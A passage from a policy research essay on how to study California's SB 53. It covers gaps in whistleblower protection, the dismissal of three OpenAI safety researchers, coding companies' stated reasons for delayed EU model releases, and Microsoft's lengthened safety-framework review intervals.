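SB 53's whistleblower protections give little help to researchers who interview developers' employees. They cover an employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. Academic interviewers are not on that list, and LawAI points out that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent.

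The protection also depends on what the person reports. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the law, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the company's own framework. Only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. LawAI says the courts may have to decide whether that group is a small safety team or a large part of the staff.

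Most of the information researchers need to study SB 53 is not about violations or dangers. For example, an employee who says "we would have run this test anyway" is reporting neither. California law protects employees who report suspected violations to a public body conducting an inquiry, but it might not protect that remark, even if the employee made it to an official state inquiry.

Contractors and outside evaluators have even less protection. According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, and contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The final law covers only employees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also lists consultants and external auditors among those left out. Outside testers are among the best witnesses to a change in testing, so this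 gap matters for research as well as safety.

The penalty for retaliation under SB 53 is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the law's other rules. LawAI considers $10,000 too little to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though an employee can also sue for damages. The California Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from public records requests. This helps protect those employees, but researchers will have to rely on the Attorney General's aggregated yearly summary instead of the reports.

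A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 may have made staff more cautious. The Associated Press reported, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

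The public accounts don't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to protect sensitive information even from an evaluator it works with, but it can also use a broad confidentiality rule as a convenient way to remove critics. Either way, interviewers face the same problem, because employees deciding whether to discuss safety testing with an outsider now have this example in mind. Researchers should record whether each interview took place before or after 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced the dismissals. Otherwise, they could mistake more guarded answers for a change in practice.

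### Coding published reasons

A researcher who can't get interviews can collect the reasons that companies give in public. The largest recent example concerns delayed releases rather than safety methods. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. 11% of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%.

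GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely reason in each of 68 cases. It "tentatively" named regulation, mainly data protection law, as the primary cause in 56. In nine cases the main cause appeared to be something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The remaining three fell in neither group.

The 68 cases represent fewer than 68 independent decisions. A model that came late to both markets evidently counts twice, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which add up to roughly 68. One company's view of European data law could also explain many of its cases. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

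The general finding would hold even if many of the judgments were wrong. Regulation is the main cause in 82% of the cases, and 22 of the 56 judgments would have to be wrong before that share fell to half. Random mistakes on that scale seem unlikely. A shared bias is more worrying, because companies that dislike European rules have a reason to blame them. According to a report carried by Space War, Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold a new model from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation, which both explained the decision and criticized the rules.

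Comparing countries can test such a statement. Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, notes that Britain and the EU have broadly the same data protection law, but that British regulators quickly decided how it applied to Meta's training of AI models. If the text of the law had been the obstacle, Meta should have had the same trouble in both places. Arnal blames the way European authorities apply the law, and GovAI reaches a similar view. A study of SB 53 would likewise ask whether developers responded to the duties themselves or to how they expected the Attorney General to enforce them.

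Differences between products can also help identify the cause of a delay. The Claude 3 Opus web app reached the EU 71 days after the US, but European software developers could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface on the same day as Americans. A legal problem with the model's training would presumably have delayed both, so the cause was more likely something about offering the app to consumers.

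A stated reason can also prove doubtful on closer reading. In 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had held back a ChatGPT feature in the EU because of the AI Act, and cited the act's ban on inferring people's emotions. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, replied that the ban applies only in workplaces and education, which left its connection to the feature unclear. OpenAI released the feature across the EU that October, although the law had not changed.

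Coders should record the stated reason separately from the evidence for it. They can check whether the law applied to the product, whether the company acted differently where the law did not apply, and whether it later reversed the decision without a change in the law. They should also note how specific the reason is, since "regulatory uncertainty" could refer to almost any rule.

Later accounts tend to state findings like these more confidently than the original study did. GovAI found "no strong evidence" that the AI Act had caused delays, and warned that the act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study and were not yet enforceable. Figueiredo (2026) drew a firmer contrast in the headline *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. In Markeviciute's article *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, John Lidiard,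 a GovAI researcher, says that European regulation "led" companies to delay some releases, without the word "tentatively".

The same approach would be harder to use for SB 53. Anyone can see that a model is missing from a European app store, but outsiders rarely learn that a developer has added or dropped an internal test, so developers often have no public decision to explain. Small dated records may be a better source than press statements. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) looks for explicit references to the AI Act on Hugging Face, including in commit messages, the short notes that developers attach to each change in a file. A commit message links a reason to a specific edit and date. But this search would miss developers who respond to a law without naming it, and a note that names the law may describe only a new paragraph in the documentation.

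### Microsoft's review interval

Microsoft publicly linked the loosening of a commitment in its safety framework to regulation, which developers rarely do. In the February 2025 version, Microsoft promised to discuss every six months how the framework might need to improve. The February 2026 version changed this to at least every twelve months. In the change log, Microsoft explains that it adjusted the timing "to align with regulatory obligations" and describes the whole update as following the EU Code, the RAISE Act and SB 53.

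The explanation is consistent with the laws. SB 53 requires a review at least once a year, and Zhu, whose collection of frameworks includes this change, notes that the EU Code also requires one at least every twelve months. But Microsoft would have complied with both if it had kept its six-month promise. A legal minimum can still lead a company to review less often if the company starts to treat the minimum as the normal standard.

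In other edits, Microsoft added harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks it tracks, although it has not yet set thresholds for either. It also promised to publish all material revisions within 30 days, which matches SB 53's deadline. In the previous version, Microsoft said only that it would publish updates "where appropriate" when it adopted them.

Microsoft loosened a second schedule and gave a different reason. It had promised to repeat its deeper tests of a model's dangerous capabilities at least every six months, but now promises to repeat them when the model's risk profile changes materially, citing "emerging industry standards" in the change log. It still promises a basic screening every six months. Both edits commit Microsoft to doing something less often, but a coder who relied on the stated reasons would attribute one to the law and the other to industry standards.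 The real reason could be the same for both, for example that staff found the six-month schedule too demanding.

A researcher could probably settle much of this in an hour-long interview by asking whether Microsoft held its six-monthly discussion in August 2025, who proposed the longer interval, and whether anyone argued for keeping the old one. An email from a lawyer warning that a missed six-month review could now bring a fine would be strong evidence that SB 53 led Microsoft to loosen its promise. Minutes showing that staff still meet twice a year would mean the practice had not changed.
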